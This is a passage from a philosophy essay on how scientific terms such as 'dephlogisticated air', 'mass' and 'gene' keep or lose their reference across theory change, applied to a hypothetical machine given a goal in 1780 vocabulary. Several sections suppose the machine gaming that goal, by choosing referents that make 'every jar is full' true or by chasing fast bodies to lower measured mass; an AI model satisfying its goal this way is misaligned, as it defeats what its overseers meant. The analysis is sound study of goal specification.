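Kuhn thought water was more typical. H2O can be ice or steam as well as a liquid, but chemists in 1750 took liquidity to be essential to water and counted steam as a different substance. To pick out what they called "water", we have to say "liquid H2O". Kuhn asked why, if a kind can require two properties, it shouldn't require three or four, which would return us to deciding which properties are essential. Only in the 1780s did chemists begin to treat solid, liquid and gas as states of a single substance. They couldn't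 have done this for water while still sorting everything else by the old scheme. Newton's physics required a similar change, reclassifying circular motions, which people had thought needed no force, as forced, and steady motion in a straight line as unforced. Kuhn called such a change *redubbing*, and he held that a name keeps a fixed referent only between one redubbing and the next.

Kuhn rejected Putnam's account of Twin Earth for a related reason. A compound with a formula as long as XYZ's would be too heavy to evaporate at ordinary temperatures, so it couldn't fall as rain. Visitors who found lakes of it should therefore report home that "something is badly wrong with chemical theory". In Kuhn's view, we can't hold chemistry fixed and vary only what fills the lakes, because "H2O" gets its meaning from chemistry.

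In *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference* (2025), McDowell argues that philosophers are wrong to read Kuhn, as they usually have, as a description theorist whom Kripke and Putnam refuted. Kuhn called the causal analysis of names "a great advance" and thought something similar should hold for kinds. He said it lets us trace the Earth, the Moon and Mercury through the Copernican revolution, but not the kind *planet*. According to McDowell, Kuhn's main addition was that a kind needs many acts of pointing. If I show you a galvanometer needle and tell you that electric charge made it move, you still can't recognize charge in a thunderstorm. You also have to learn which things are not charge, because a magnet can move the needle too.

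These contrasting cases resemble Stanford and Kitcher's foils but play a larger part. In McDowell's reading, the contrasts are part of what a kind term means, so a revolution that rearranges them redubs the term even if many of the same samples stay in place. Dismissing incommensurability therefore requires showing, for each word, that no redubbing took place, and citing Kripke is not enough. Sankey disagrees. He thinks the referents of old and new terms overlap enough for scientists to compare the theories.

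Kuhn's water example is less damaging to the causal theory than he suggests. He admits in a footnote that the everyday word "water" has behaved much like "gold" throughout its history, and that his point concerns its use by scientists and philosophers. Even for that use, a defender of Kripke can say that steam was always the same kind of stuff as the liquid in the flask and that the chemists of 1750 were wrong to exclude it. Whether that is right depends on whether the chemists had named the stuff as a substance or as a liquid. This is the qua problem again, since pointing at the flask does not settle which they did.

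### Was radium G lead?

Schloeder tests the idea of a fixed baptism against the discovery of isotopes. In 1913 the chemist Frederick Soddy reported that ten places in the periodic table contained over forty distinct substances. Those that shared a place differed in weight, but chemists could not separate them. One of the substances, then called radium G, is the end product of the decay of radium. Its calculated atomic weight was 206.0, while the standard tables gave 207.1 for lead. Soddy predicted that such end products would turn out to be lead. His colleague Alexander Russell thought that radium G was a different element that chemists could not separate from lead. Soddy used both descriptions, and so did other chemists for about ten years, until it became standard to speak of several isotopes of one element. Schloeder finds no sign in their publications that anyone argued about what "lead"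 really meant. The chemists seem to have used whichever description was more convenient.

Schloeder argues that if a baptism had fixed the referent of "lead" by its inner constitution, there would already have been a fact about whether radium G was lead. Scientists ought to discover such facts rather than decide them. But the chemists did decide, and did nothing improper, so there was no such fact and no baptism had fixed the referent. He concludes that "lead" had what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann in 1945 called *open texture*, meaning that however carefully people define a word, a case may turn up that its past use does not settle. This differs from vagueness, because the question would arise even for a sample that was pure down to the last atom.

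I don't think the case of lead proves this. Scientists often change a definition for convenience without denying any fact, so the absence of a debate in 1913 is weak evidence about what the word had meant. Schloeder answers that the causal theory becomes idle if scientists can ignore the facts it posits, but they could respect those facts and still decide to use the word differently. The samples also support Soddy's view. About a quarter of the atoms in ordinary lead are of the same isotope as radium G, so whoever first named lead already had some of that isotope. The atoms in those samples all had 82 protons but differed in atomic weight.

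### A sample for the machine

Suppose the engineers of 1780 had sealed a jar of the gas they wanted and written the goal as "fill the other jars with the same kind of stuff as in this one". The machine could then replace its whole theory of chemistry, and even delete the old one, without losing track of what the goal referred to. It could test the jar again with its new instruments, find that it held oxygen, and keep heating calx. This is an advantage over a goal written as a description.

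But "the same kind" can mean several things. If the kind is *gas*, nitrogen qualifies. If it is *gas in which a candle burns brightly*, nitrous oxide qualifies, though patients would suffocate in it. If it is *the element oxygen*, the machine may use ozone, a form of oxygen that injures the lungs. If the machine has learned that liquid and gas are two states of one substance, it may fill the jars with liquid oxygen at about −183 °C. As with mass and the pump, the choice of kind matters only once the machine can do more than heat calx.

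Foils would help exclude gases that were already known. Priestley had made nitrous oxide and found that animals died in it, so the engineers could have set a jar of it beside the sample with the instruction "not this". They could not have done the same with ozone, which chemists did not identify until about 1840. A false theory can also lead people to choose the wrong foils. The engineers might well have included a jar of common air, which they thought was a different stuff from dephlogisticated air but which is about a fifth oxygen. If the machine applies Stanford and Kitcher's rule by checking whether a foil contains oxygen, it will rule out the right answer and conclude that the goal term refers to nothing. To avoid this, it must take the relevant constitution to be "consisting almost entirely of oxygen".

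On the causal theory, a successful baptism gives a word one referent, which the word keeps through any change of belief. A baptism can also fail. If the sealed jar turned out to contain a mixture with no common constitution behind its properties, the machine would have a reason to stop and ask. But the theory doesn't guarantee that the machine can find out what it needs to know. Hoefer and Martí accept that speakers may be unable to tell whether their words refer to anything, and they compare this to knowledge, which also depends on how things are outside the mind. People can live with that uncertainty, but the machine has to choose what to put in the jars. If the engineers left no foils and no record of what they cared about, the facts that settle the referent may be lost.

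Mass is harder to treat this way, because no sample has mass and nothing else. The engineers could point to a balance and define "mass" as whatever quantity makes its pan go down. That quantity decreases when a gas cools, so under this definition the machine should chill the chamber. But the engineers also used "mass" for the quantity of matter in a body, and chilling the gas removes no matter. Both uses go back to Newton's time through an unbroken chain of speakers.

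## Partial denotation and indeterminate reference, 1973 to 1984

On both the description theory and the causal-historical theory, a word has one referent or none. In *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), Hartry Field argued that Newton's "mass" fits neither case. Relativity distinguishes two quantities that Newton's physics did not, and nothing Newton or his followers said or did singled out one of them. In Field's view, the word stood in a weaker relation to both.

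One of these quantities is *proper mass*, which most physicists now call rest mass and write as m. It belongs to the body and has the same value for every observer. The other is relativistic mass, γm, where

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and v is the body's speed relative to the observer. For a body at rest, γ is 1 and the two quantities are equal. At 0.6c, γ is 1.25. The Earth travels round the sun at about 30 kilometres a second, one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and at that speed the two quantities differ by about five micrograms for a one-kilogram body. Nobody in 1780 could have noticed.

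Newtonian physicists accepted both of these sentences:

- Momentum is mass times velocity.
- Mass is the same for all observers.

Suppose a body with a rest mass of 1 kg passes the laboratory at 0.6c. In relativity, its momentum is γmv, which is 0.75 in units of kilograms times the speed of light. Its relativistic mass times its velocity is also 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, but its rest mass times its velocity is only 0.6. So the first sentence is true of relativistic mass and false of rest mass. The body's relativistic mass is 1.25 kg for an observer in the laboratory and 1 kg for an observer moving with the body, but its rest mass is 1 kg for both. So the second sentence is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass.

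No other quantity would do better. If momentum is mass times velocity, then mass is momentum divided by velocity, which is γm, and γm varies from one observer to another. This is also a problem for Kuhn's claim that Newton's word had a different referent from Einstein's, because if relativity is true, nothing has all the properties that Newton gave to mass.

One could say that "mass" referred to rest mass and that Newton was slightly wrong about momentum, or that it referred to relativistic mass and that he was wrong to think mass is the same for all observers. Field saw no fact that favoured either choice. Lewis's 1970 rule, under which a word with two equally good candidates refers to nothing, would avoid the choice. But under that rule, someone who said that a cannonball has more mass than a musket ball would have said nothing true. Lewis later gave up the rule. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984),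 he allowed a term to refer equally to two imperfect candidates when neither is much better than the other, and he used Field's "mass" as his example.

### Truth on every assignment

A term *partially denotes* each of several things when no fact makes one of them its sole referent. Field wrote that "mass", as Newton used it, "partially denoted proper mass and partially denoted relativistic mass" (quoted in Rivadulla 2004, *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*). It therefore fully denoted neither.

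Field's rule for sentences that contain such a term uses *admissible assignments*, each of which is a choice of one candidate for each term. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible assignment, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

| Sentence | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity. | false | true | neither |
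| Mass is the same for all observers. | true | false | neither |
| Of two bodies moving at the same speed, the one with more mass has more momentum. | true | true | true |
| A body loses mass as it speeds up. | false | false | false |

Much of what Newtonian physicists said about mass is true under this rule, because the truth of their claims rarely depended on which of the two candidates "mass" referred to. Oddly, the rule can also make a combined sentence false when neither half is false on its own. If the first two sentences in the table are joined with "and", the result is false on both assignments, because the first half is false if "mass" is rest mass and the second is false if it is relativistic mass. Newton's theory as a whole, which includes both claims, is therefore false. Likewise, "either momentum is mass times velocity or mass is the same for all observers" is true, although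 neither half is true on its own.

These results depend on giving "mass" the same referent throughout a sentence. If the first "mass" could refer to relativistic mass and the second to rest mass, the sentence with "and" would be true on one assignment. Someone who thinks Newton was talking about different quantities on different occasions could accept that, but Field holds that the word is indeterminate in every use. Christina McLeish later revived partial reference in a different form.

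A community can remove the indeterminacy by narrowing its use of a word. Physicists who say "rest mass", or who reserve "mass" for m, refer to only one quantity. Field called this a *denotational refinement*. It fixes what the word refers to from then on, but it doesn't change what the word referred to when the engineers of 1780 wrote it into a goal.

### Was it rest mass all along?

John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in 1977 that Newton's term "mass" had a single referent. In a passage that Rivadulla quotes, they claim "strong evidence" for the hypothesis that it denoted the same thing as "proper mass". Rivadulla agrees and objects only to the word "proper", because he thinks physics has no other mass to distinguish it from.

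His argument starts from the way relativity combines energy and momentum. Observers in relative motion disagree about a body's energy E and its momentum p, but they agree about

(E/c)² − p² = m²c²

For the one-kilogram body at 0.6c, in units where c is 1, the energy is 1.25 and the momentum is 0.75, and 1.25² − 0.75² = 1. An observer moving with the body finds an energy of 1 and no momentum, and 1² − 0² = 1. Rest mass is the same for both observers, so it is a property of the body itself, as Newton took mass to be. Feyerabend had said that mass in relativity is a relation between a body and a frame of reference, and Rivadulla replies that this is true of energy and momentum but not of mass.

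In Newton's physics, mass is also the force on a body divided by the acceleration it produces. Rivadulla reports that the philosopher Roberto Torretti objected to relativistic mass in 1999 because it is not normally equal to this ratio. In relativity, the force needed for a given acceleration a is γ³ma along the direction of motion and γma at right angles to it. At 0.6c the two factors are about 1.95 and 1.25, so the ratio equals the relativistic mass only when the force acts at right angles to the motion. Rivadulla thinks the talk of two masses misled Torretti, and he uses the same equations to defend rest mass, arguing that the ratio is always proportional to m because γ is a pure number. But the ratio is also a pure number times γm, so this argument doesn't favour either candidate. Einstein advised against speaking of relativistic mass, writing in a 1948 letter that "no clear definition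 can be given" for it.

The sentence about momentum still seems to favour relativistic mass, but a defender of rest mass has a reply. Newton's physics had one time for everybody, so he had no reason to specify whose clock measures a velocity. In relativity, a clock that travels with the body runs slow by the factor γ. Dividing the distance the body covers in the laboratory by the time on the laboratory's clock gives v, while dividing it by the time on the body's own clock gives γv. The momentum γmv is therefore relativistic mass times the first velocity, or rest mass times the second. Rivadulla's equations use a velocity of the second kind. If "velocity" means γv, both Newtonian sentences are true of rest mass.

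This point strongly supports Earman and Fine, but it settles the reference of "mass" by changing the reference of "velocity". A Newtonian who timed a carriage with a watch from the roadside was measuring v. It would be equally reasonable to conclude that "velocity" also partially denoted two quantities, and that physicists after 1905 had to refine both words together.

Other Newtonian beliefs favour relativistic mass, including the conservation of mass, which Kuhn stressed. When the electron and positron annihilate in the mirrored chamber, the total relativistic mass stays the same, unlike the sum of the rest masses. Max Jammer, a historian of physics, saw no convincing reason to identify rest mass with Newtonian mass.

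Present usage doesn't decide the matter either. Vargas (2009), in *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto del "masa relativística"*, considers what abandoning relativistic mass means for Kuhn's theory of science, but not everyone has abandoned the concept. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, finds it obvious that relativity has two masses, just as it has two times. In any case, a quantity doesn't cease to exist when physicists stop using it. Relativistic mass is a body's total energy divided by c², and nobody proposes to drop energy. The case for rest mass is good when we ask which candidate is intrinsic to a single body, but it is weaker for a chamber full of gas, which is what the imagined machine has to deal with.

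### "Keep the mass low" on two readings

Suppose the machine has learned relativity and must leave exactly one of three bodies in its chamber. Masses are in kilograms, and speeds are relative to the engineers' workshop.

| Option | Speed | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8c | 1.0 | 1.67 |
| B | at rest | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C | at rest | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At 0.8c, γ is 1/√(1 − 0.64) = 1/0.6, or about 1.67. "C has less mass than A" and "C has less mass than B" are both true on either reading of "mass", so the machine should leave C in the chamber and doesn't have to settle which reading was meant. For the same reason, it can keep pumping gas out of the chamber, which Lewis's 1970 rule would have stopped.

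If C isn't available, the readings conflict. A has the lower rest mass and B has the lower relativistic mass, so "A has less mass than B" is neither true nor false. On Field's account, no further research into physics or into the engineers' use of the word would change that.

The machine could leave A and B unranked. It would then prefer one option to another only if the first was lower on both readings, and it could ask for instructions whenever the readings disagreed. If nobody answers, it needs a policy for choosing between unranked options, and some simple policies can leave it worse off. For example, a third option, A′, could be a body with a rest mass of 1.1 moving at 0.8c, which has a relativistic mass of about 1.83. A′ is worse than A on both readings but unranked against B. A machine that accepts any swap between unranked options could exchange A for B and then B for A′, ending up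 with more mass on both readings than it started with. It could prevent this by recording the options it has given up and refusing anything worse than one of them.

The machine could instead give the readings weights. If rest mass has weight w and relativistic mass has weight 1 − w, A scores 1.67 − 0.67w and B scores 1.2. The scores are equal at w = 0.7. The machine chooses A if w is higher and B if it is lower. With equal weights, A scores about 1.33, so the machine chooses B. This produces a complete ranking, but someone has to choose w. On Field's account, w can't be the probability that "mass" meant rest mass, because there is no fact about whether it did. The machine could assign a probability to Earman and Fine being right that there is such a fact, but it would still need a way to choose if they are wrong.

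The remaining possibility is to stipulate one reading. If the engineers or the machine stipulate rest mass, A beats B, and the machine has no reason to slow anything down. If they stipulate relativistic mass, they must also specify whose measurements count, because the value depends on the observer. In a laboratory that moves along with A, A is at rest and has a relativistic mass of 1.0, while B and C move at 0.8c and have relativistic masses of 2.0 and 1.5. This changes the order of the options to A first, C second and B last. A machine that measured relativistic mass relative to itself could therefore improve its score by chasing fast-moving bodies.

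This also qualifies the verdict on C, which is lowest on both readings only because the table fixes the observer as someone in the workshop. If "mass" partially denoted relativistic mass as measured by every possible observer, A would be lower than C on some readings, and even that comparison would be neither true nor false. The more candidates an account admits, the fewer options the machine can rank. Field's rule applies to a list of candidates but doesn't supply one. The list matters even more for "dephlogisticated air". If the term partially denotes both oxygen and air without oxygen, then "this jar of oxygen contains dephlogisticated air" is neither true nor false, and the same goes for a jar of nitrogen. The machine could infer from this that it should ask someone, but not which gas to use in the meantime.

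The engineers could not have listed the candidates in 1780, since nobody then could tell them apart. The machine can list them only after it has adopted the new theory, and later physics might show that rest mass is also two quantities. But the engineers could have recorded a policy for these cases, such as "when our words turn out to fit several things, do only what is better on all of them".

### When every word is open to reinterpretation

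Field's indeterminacy concerns only a few words, and relativity explains why they have two candidate referents. W. V. Quine had argued for a far more general indeterminacy in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language, one of whom says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs by. The linguist will write down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. The linguist can't tell which of these the word refers to by pointing or by asking "gavagai?" on other occasions. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine held that the reference of the parts of a sentence stays open even after we have fixed how to translate the whole, which is known as the *inscrutability of reference*.

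The linguist does have a reason to choose "rabbit". Quine thought linguists follow the maxim, quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), that a short expression is likely to refer to something that lasts, is fairly uniform, and moves as a whole against its background. He regarded this as a practical habit with no objective basis. One could object that if "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part", combining it with a word that means "white" might seem to produce a phrase that fits a brown rabbit with a white foot. A defender of Quine can reinterpret "white" too, so that it applies to any part of a rabbit that is white overall. In *Gavagai again*, Williams (2008) notes that Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor had proposed counterexamples and others had suggested repairs, but that nobody had set out the rival interpretations in detail.

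Putnam, who had helped to found the causal theory, gave a more mechanical argument in the late 1970s and in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda 1997) illustrates it with three words and five things, but a world containing only a jar, a pump and a balance is enough. The jar is glass, the pump and the balance are brass, and a hose runs from the jar to the pump. The argument then changes the referents of every word at once, replacing the jar with the pump, the pump with the balance and the balance with the jar.

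| Expression | Usual assignment | Shuffled assignment |
|---|---|---|
| "the jar" | the jar | the pump |
| "the pump" | the pump | the balance |
| "the balance" | the balance | the jar |
| "is glass" | the jar | the pump |
| "is brass" | the pump and the balance | the balance and the jar |
| "is connected to" | the jar to the pump | the pump to the balance |

On the shuffled assignment, "the jar is glass" is about the pump, and it is still true because "is glass" now applies to the pump. "The balance is glass" is about the jar and is still false. "The jar is connected to the pump" is about the pump and the balance, and is true because "is connected to" now applies to that pair. Every sentence built from these words keeps its truth value, because a thing falls under a shuffled predicate exactly when the thing it replaced fell under the original one. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability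 of Reference*, calls a similar reinterpretation Quine's favourite argument. It uses a *proxy function*, which replaces each object with another.

If all that matters is truth on every admissible assignment, this shuffle is harmless in a way that Field's two readings of "mass" are not. Whether A has less mass than B depends on which of Field's readings is used, but every sentence has the same truth value on the usual and shuffled assignments. Putnam extended the argument to possible situations by letting the shuffle vary from one situation to another, so that a sentence about a cat on a mat is true in exactly the same situations when its words refer to other things. A machine that ranks situations by whether "the jar is full" is true in them would produce the same ranking on either assignment.

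The danger comes from a related argument of Putnam's that uses the same technique. It supposes that nothing determines what words refer to except that our theory should come out true, a view Lewis calls *global descriptivism*. This view applies the description theory to the whole vocabulary at once, so there are no older words with settled referents in which to describe the new ones. As a result, Lewis says, almost any world can satisfy almost any theory. A consistent theory is true in some model, and we can copy that model onto any large enough collection of things by letting those things stand in for the model's objects. Putnam concluded that an ideal theory, one that passes every test we could set it, could not be false. Lewis notes that M. H. A. Newman had anticipated the argument in a 1928 criticism of Bertrand Russell.

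This would be disastrous for the machine. Suppose that after the chemical revolution it looked for referents for its old words, and required only that its old theory and the statement "every jar is full of dephlogisticated air" be true. As long as the theory and the statement are consistent with each other and the world contains enough things, some assignment of referents would make both true, whatever was in the jars. The machine could then meet its goal just by choosing what its words refer to. Under global descriptivism it would also never find that "phlogiston" referred to nothing.

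### Lewis's eligible referents

Lewis thought Putnam's conclusion incredible and took the argument to show that something besides our theory must constrain reference. The obvious suggestion is causation. Perhaps "the jar" refers to the jar because the jar causes people to say "the jar". Putnam's answer is that "causes fix reference" is one more piece of theory, and we can find an assignment that makes it true along with the rest by reinterpreting "causes".

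Lewis replied that this confuses a constraint with a statement of it. If reference depends on causes, an assignment has to pick out the actual causes, and making the sentence about causes come out true is not enough. For example, a wire connects the imagined machine's balance to its memory whether or not the machine has a correct theory of wires. If reference depends on that wire, reinterpreting the word "wire" can't redirect the reference. Lewis admitted that a determined sceptic can't lose the debate, because the sceptic can always ask what the words in this reply refer to, but he thought this doesn't show that the sceptic is right.

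Lewis preferred a constraint on the referents themselves, which he credited to G. H. Merrill. Some things belong together because they are alike in nature, others only because someone has listed them together. Lewis's example of a poor referent is the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. The silver things are a better class than the metal things, which are a better class than the green things. Lewis called the better candidates more *eligible*. The most eligible properties are those discovered by fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less eligible the more steps it takes to define them in terms of these. The correct assignment of referents strikes the best balance between making what we say true and choosing eligible referents. Later philosophers named the idea *reference magnetism*.

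Because the two aims can conflict, a theory can now be false. If every assignment that makes phlogiston theory true has "phlogiston" and "burns" refer to miscellaneous collections, an assignment that makes the theory false may be better overall. The machine would then have to fill its jars to meet its goal. In another paper, *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen observes that Lewis's solution depends on a claim about the world, namely that classes divide into natural and arbitrary ones. Lewis accepted this, and argued that anyone who takes physics at face value already accepts it, since physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental.

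He did not claim that eligibility settles every case. In a footnote, he says that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if less eligible at all, so eligibility may not resolve Quine's original example. In the 2020s, work on natural latents offered a more formal answer to Quine's worry.

The machine could not make eligibility constrain what its words refer to just by adding the sentence "my words refer to natural kinds" to its memory, since Putnam could reinterpret that sentence too. If Lewis is right, the constraint holds without the sentence, and the machine's physics is its best evidence about which referents are eligible. That evidence would rule out an assignment that swaps the jar for the pump in some situations and for the balance in others, but it helps much less with A and B. Relativistic mass takes a longer definition than rest mass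 if we start from m and v, but a very short one if we start from energy. Lewis himself counted Newton's "mass" among the moderate indeterminacies whose existence "is not to be denied".

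## Reference that varies with the occasion, 1978 to 2017

Field held that the reference of Newton's "mass" was indeterminate every time Newton used it. In 1978 Philip Kitcher proposed that a scientific word can have more than one candidate referent in a different way, by referring to one thing on one occasion and to something else, or to nothing, on another. His case study was Priestley's "dephlogisticated air".

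Philosophers call each particular use of a word a *token* of it. Priestley sometimes used the phrase for whatever is left when the substance that burning bodies emit is removed from the air. Burning bodies emit no such substance, so these tokens referred to nothing. At other times he was talking about the gas that he had made in his laboratory, and that he and his mice had breathed. Those tokens referred to oxygen, although Priestley had a false theory about it. When he said that this gas supports combustion better than ordinary air, he said something true. Kitcher found "true doctrines trying to escape from flawed language" in the writings of the phlogiston chemists.

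*The Flight to Reference* (Bishop and Stich, 1998) sets out the version of the theory in Kitcher's 1993 book *The Advancement of Science*. A token refers in the *descriptive* mode when the speaker mainly intends to pick out whatever fits a certain description. In the *baptismal* mode, the speaker mainly intends to pick out something present, or the kind it belongs to. In the *conformist* mode, the speaker intends to refer to whatever other people referred to, and a chain of use leads back to a token in one of the other modes. A chemist who had only read about Priestley's gas would usually have used the phrase this way. Kitcher kept both the description theory and the causal-historical theory, and applied each to some tokens.

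### Reference potential

Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, calls the event that links a token of a word to its referent the token's *initiating event*. In such an event, someone either is in causal contact with a thing or forms an intention to refer to whatever fits a description. The *reference potential* of a word for a speaker is the set of events the speaker is disposed to accept as initiating events for it. Speakers who would accept the same events belong to one linguistic community with respect to that word, however much their other beliefs differ.

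For Priestley, the reference potential of "dephlogisticated air" included both the description in terms of phlogiston and his encounters with the gas in his vessels. Anyone who uses one phrase for both presupposes that they pick out the same thing, and Kitcher calls a word *theory-laden* when its use rests on such a presupposition. Scientists who find that the presupposition is false may drop some of the initiating events, and new discoveries may add others. A word's reference potential can gradually change until none of the original events remain in it.

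Kitcher used this to explain what was right in Kuhn's and Feyerabend's talk of incommensurability. No modern word refers in all the ways that Priestley's phrase did, so the phrase has no exact translation. But a modern chemist can say what each use of it referred to.

Kitcher finds the referent of a token by asking which hypothesis about its reference best explains why the speaker said what they did. The explanation should respect the *principle of humanity*, which Richard Grandy proposed in 1973. Under this principle, interpreters assume, as far as possible, that a speaker's beliefs and desires relate to each other and to the world as ours do. Suppose Priestley wrote that a mouse had lived unusually long in dephlogisticated air. His reason would be that he had watched a mouse in a vessel of oxygen, so the token would refer to oxygen. If he wrote instead that dephlogisticated air absorbs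 phlogiston because it has none of its own, his definition of the term would explain the sentence better.

Scientists usually want to refer to what their colleagues refer to, to natural kinds, and to things they can specify. These aims can conflict, and Kitcher imagines two scientists who privately resolve the conflict in different ways. One means to refer to a natural kind and hopes her description fits it, but will abandon the description if it doesn't. The other means to refer to whatever fits his description and hopes it is a natural kind, but will keep the description even if it isn't. The two may say the same thing in public. Keeping the description can be sensible, because a strict definition lets researchers in a young field collect comparable results before anyone knows what the natural kinds are.

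### Where one gene ends

Papineau cited "gene" as a word that fits several kinds of DNA segment, and Kitcher explains how this came about. In 1913 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant was studying fruit flies, some with white eyes and some with eosin (pinkish) eyes. He concluded that the two mutations were variants of a single gene, always inherited together. But paired chromosomes can exchange segments, and with a larger sample of flies he would probably have seen an exchange between the two mutations.

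Kitcher suggests that Sturtevant used "gene" for a stretch within which no exchange can occur, so his claim was false. But later geneticists used white and eosin as a standard example of two variants of one gene. In their arguments, "gene" referred to a stretch that covered both mutations. Sturtevant's mistake had given the word a new way of referring, and Kitcher calls the case exactly parallel to Priestley's.

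In the 1950s Seymour Benzer separated the two uses. He introduced the *cistron*, a stretch of DNA that functions as a unit, and a test for whether two mutations lie in the same cistron. If both mutations are on one chromosome, the organism is normal because the partner chromosome is undamaged. If each chromosome has one of the mutations, the organism is abnormal when they damage the same cistron, because neither chromosome has a working copy of it, and normal otherwise.

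The result still depends on which traits the experimenter checks. Two mutations may each produce a slightly faulty enzyme that works well enough for the organism to look normal. The test then assigns the mutations to different units, even when a single stretch of DNA codes for the whole protein chain.

Kitcher thought biologists could either narrow the word "gene", as Benzer did, or keep several uses and describe the DNA directly whenever a misunderstanding is likely. He observed that geneticists had begun to ask how the genetic material replicates instead of how genes replicate. An agent can't always rephrase its goal so easily. If a machine has to preserve as many different genes as possible in a seed bank, even a perfect description of all the DNA may not determine what it should count.

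### Choosing the referent with hindsight

Priestley thought that all his ways of picking out dephlogisticated air picked out the same gas, so he had no reason to rank them. We rank them because we know that they don't all pick out the same gas. Kitcher's interpreter therefore seems to choose the referent using knowledge that the speaker lacked.

Christina McLeish pressed this objection in 2005. She asked what could make one of Priestley's tokens refer to oxygen and another to nothing, and considered three answers. If beliefs make the difference, the relevant ones are those of modern speakers, so Priestley's success in referring would depend on our minds, which would violate the principle of humanity. If facts outside anyone's mind make the difference, such as the presence of oxygen in the vessel, the qua problem returns, because the gas belongs to many kinds. The third answer is that the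 difference depends on what Priestley would have said if he had known better. McLeish doubted that there is a fact about this, and saw no reason why it should determine what his actual words referred to.

Putnam's principle of the benefit of the doubt relied on the same sort of imagined conversation. The real Priestley heard about Lavoisier's theory and still defended phlogiston until he died in 1804, so the imagined Priestley has to be easier to persuade.

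The objection is weaker against laboratory reports than against general claims. We don't need modern chemistry to see that a remark about a mouse tested that morning concerned the gas in the vessel, even if the remark leaves open which kind the gas was a sample of. But in "dephlogisticated air is the purest air", the term's reference could be fixed by the gas in the vessel or by the definition. For a sentence like that, we may have little basis for applying Kitcher's rule beyond our wish to credit Priestley with a discovery. McLeish made a similar complaint about intuitions, which she found unstable in just the cases that philosophers dispute.

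In 2006 McLeish proposed that many terms of this kind partially referred and partially failed to refer. This extends Field's partial denotation to terms that may refer to nothing. "Dephlogisticated air", for example, partially refers to oxygen and partially fails to refer. Under Field's rule, Priestley's claim about combustion would not be true, because it isn't true when the phrase refers to nothing. McLeish's account is *disjunctive*, meaning roughly that a claim is true if it is true on one assignment.

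*Partial reference, scientific realism and possible worlds* objects that this makes past theories true too easily. If nothing distinguishes the descriptions that fix a term's reference from those that people merely associate with it, each claim in an old theory can help select a referent that makes the claim true. One could then know the theory was true without experiments.

Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, calls the problem of hindsight the retrospection problem. Historians select the beliefs that fix reference after the event, but the people they study made no such selection. He looked to partial reference for a solution but concluded that McLeish's version leads to "a deeply confused semantics for realism". He therefore kept Kitcher's idea that a word can have several ways of referring and moved it closer to the description theory. Hao, by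 contrast, defends a hybrid theory that ties a term to an exact causal description.

### Did the catoblepas exist?

Kitcher took his examples from scientists, while Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016), in *Ambiguous Reference*, tested a related idea on ordinary speakers. They argue that words for natural kinds sometimes have a causal-historical reading and sometimes a descriptive one, depending on the conversation, and they trace this view to Kitcher. One of their stories was about the "catoblepas", a beast with a deadly gaze that medieval writers described after sightings of wildebeest. Catoblepas exist on a causal-historical reading, because they are wildebeest, but they never existed on a descriptive reading. The context influenced people's answers, and some people seemed to contradict themselves, as they would if they were switching between readings.

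Devitt and Porter (2021) followed this up in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, hoping to show that Kripke and Putnam had been right. They removed the deadly gaze from the story and explained that early biologists had watched wildebeest and mistaken their rough manes for scales. They gave the story to several groups, each with a different task.

| Task | People | Answered that catoblepas existed | Answered that they did not | Contradicted themselves |
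|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write what textbooks should say about catoblepas | 53 | 30 | 23 | – |
| Judge "Catoblepas were real animals that were falsely described in the Middle Ages" | 38 | 34 | 4 | – |
| Judge "Catoblepas did not really exist" | 40 | 7 | 33 | – |
| Judge both statements, one after the other | 62 | 22 | 9 | 31 |
| Choose either statement or both | 40 | 22 | 16 | 2 |

The first row leaves out 27 answers that were irrelevant or unclear, including "They were actually wildebeasts so there is no such thing as Catoblepas." People who saw only one statement mostly agreed with it, whichever it was, and their average confidence was above 8 out of 10. Half of those who judged both statements contradicted themselves.

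Devitt and Porter found no sign in the participants' explanations that they had noticed two meanings. This counts against the view that the word is ambiguous and people chose whichever reading made the sentence in front of them true. Devitt and Porter also cite a 2009 experiment by Jussi Jylkkä and colleagues in which people could answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", but only 17% did. They think the catoblepas test was faulty because the participants had just met the word for the first time, so it had no established meaning in their language for the experiment to detect.

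Studies of familiar words give mixed results. Tobia, Newman and Knobe found that people use both surface features and deeper causal properties to decide what belongs to a natural kind. In one experiment, people were more willing to count a genetically modified fish as salmon in a legal context than in a scientific one. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) reports an experiment in which 600 people considered new samples that looked just like a familiar kind but differed in deep structure, such as a water-like liquid that is not H2O. The results from three different sets of questions did not support the view that natural kind terms are ambiguous, and fitted the view that only the underlying structure matters. *Fake gnus!* (2021) argues that the earlier experiments never supported ambiguity, and that Kripke's arguments against description theories count equally against a theory that makes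 every such word descriptive on some occasions.

These results make it doubtful that ordinary speakers regularly switch between two meanings of "water". They bear less directly on Kitcher's case, in which Priestley used one phrase over a long period both for whatever fit his definition and for the gas in his vessel. Devitt and Porter's most relevant suggestion for goals is that different words may need different theories of reference. Biologists need "echidna" for explanations, so its reference depends on the animals' deep nature. People use "water" and "salmon" largely for practical purposes, so surface features may help fix their reference. Goal terms also serve practical purposes, and the engineers of 1780 may have cared as much about what the gas does for a candle or a patient as about what it is.

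### Which gas goes in the jars?

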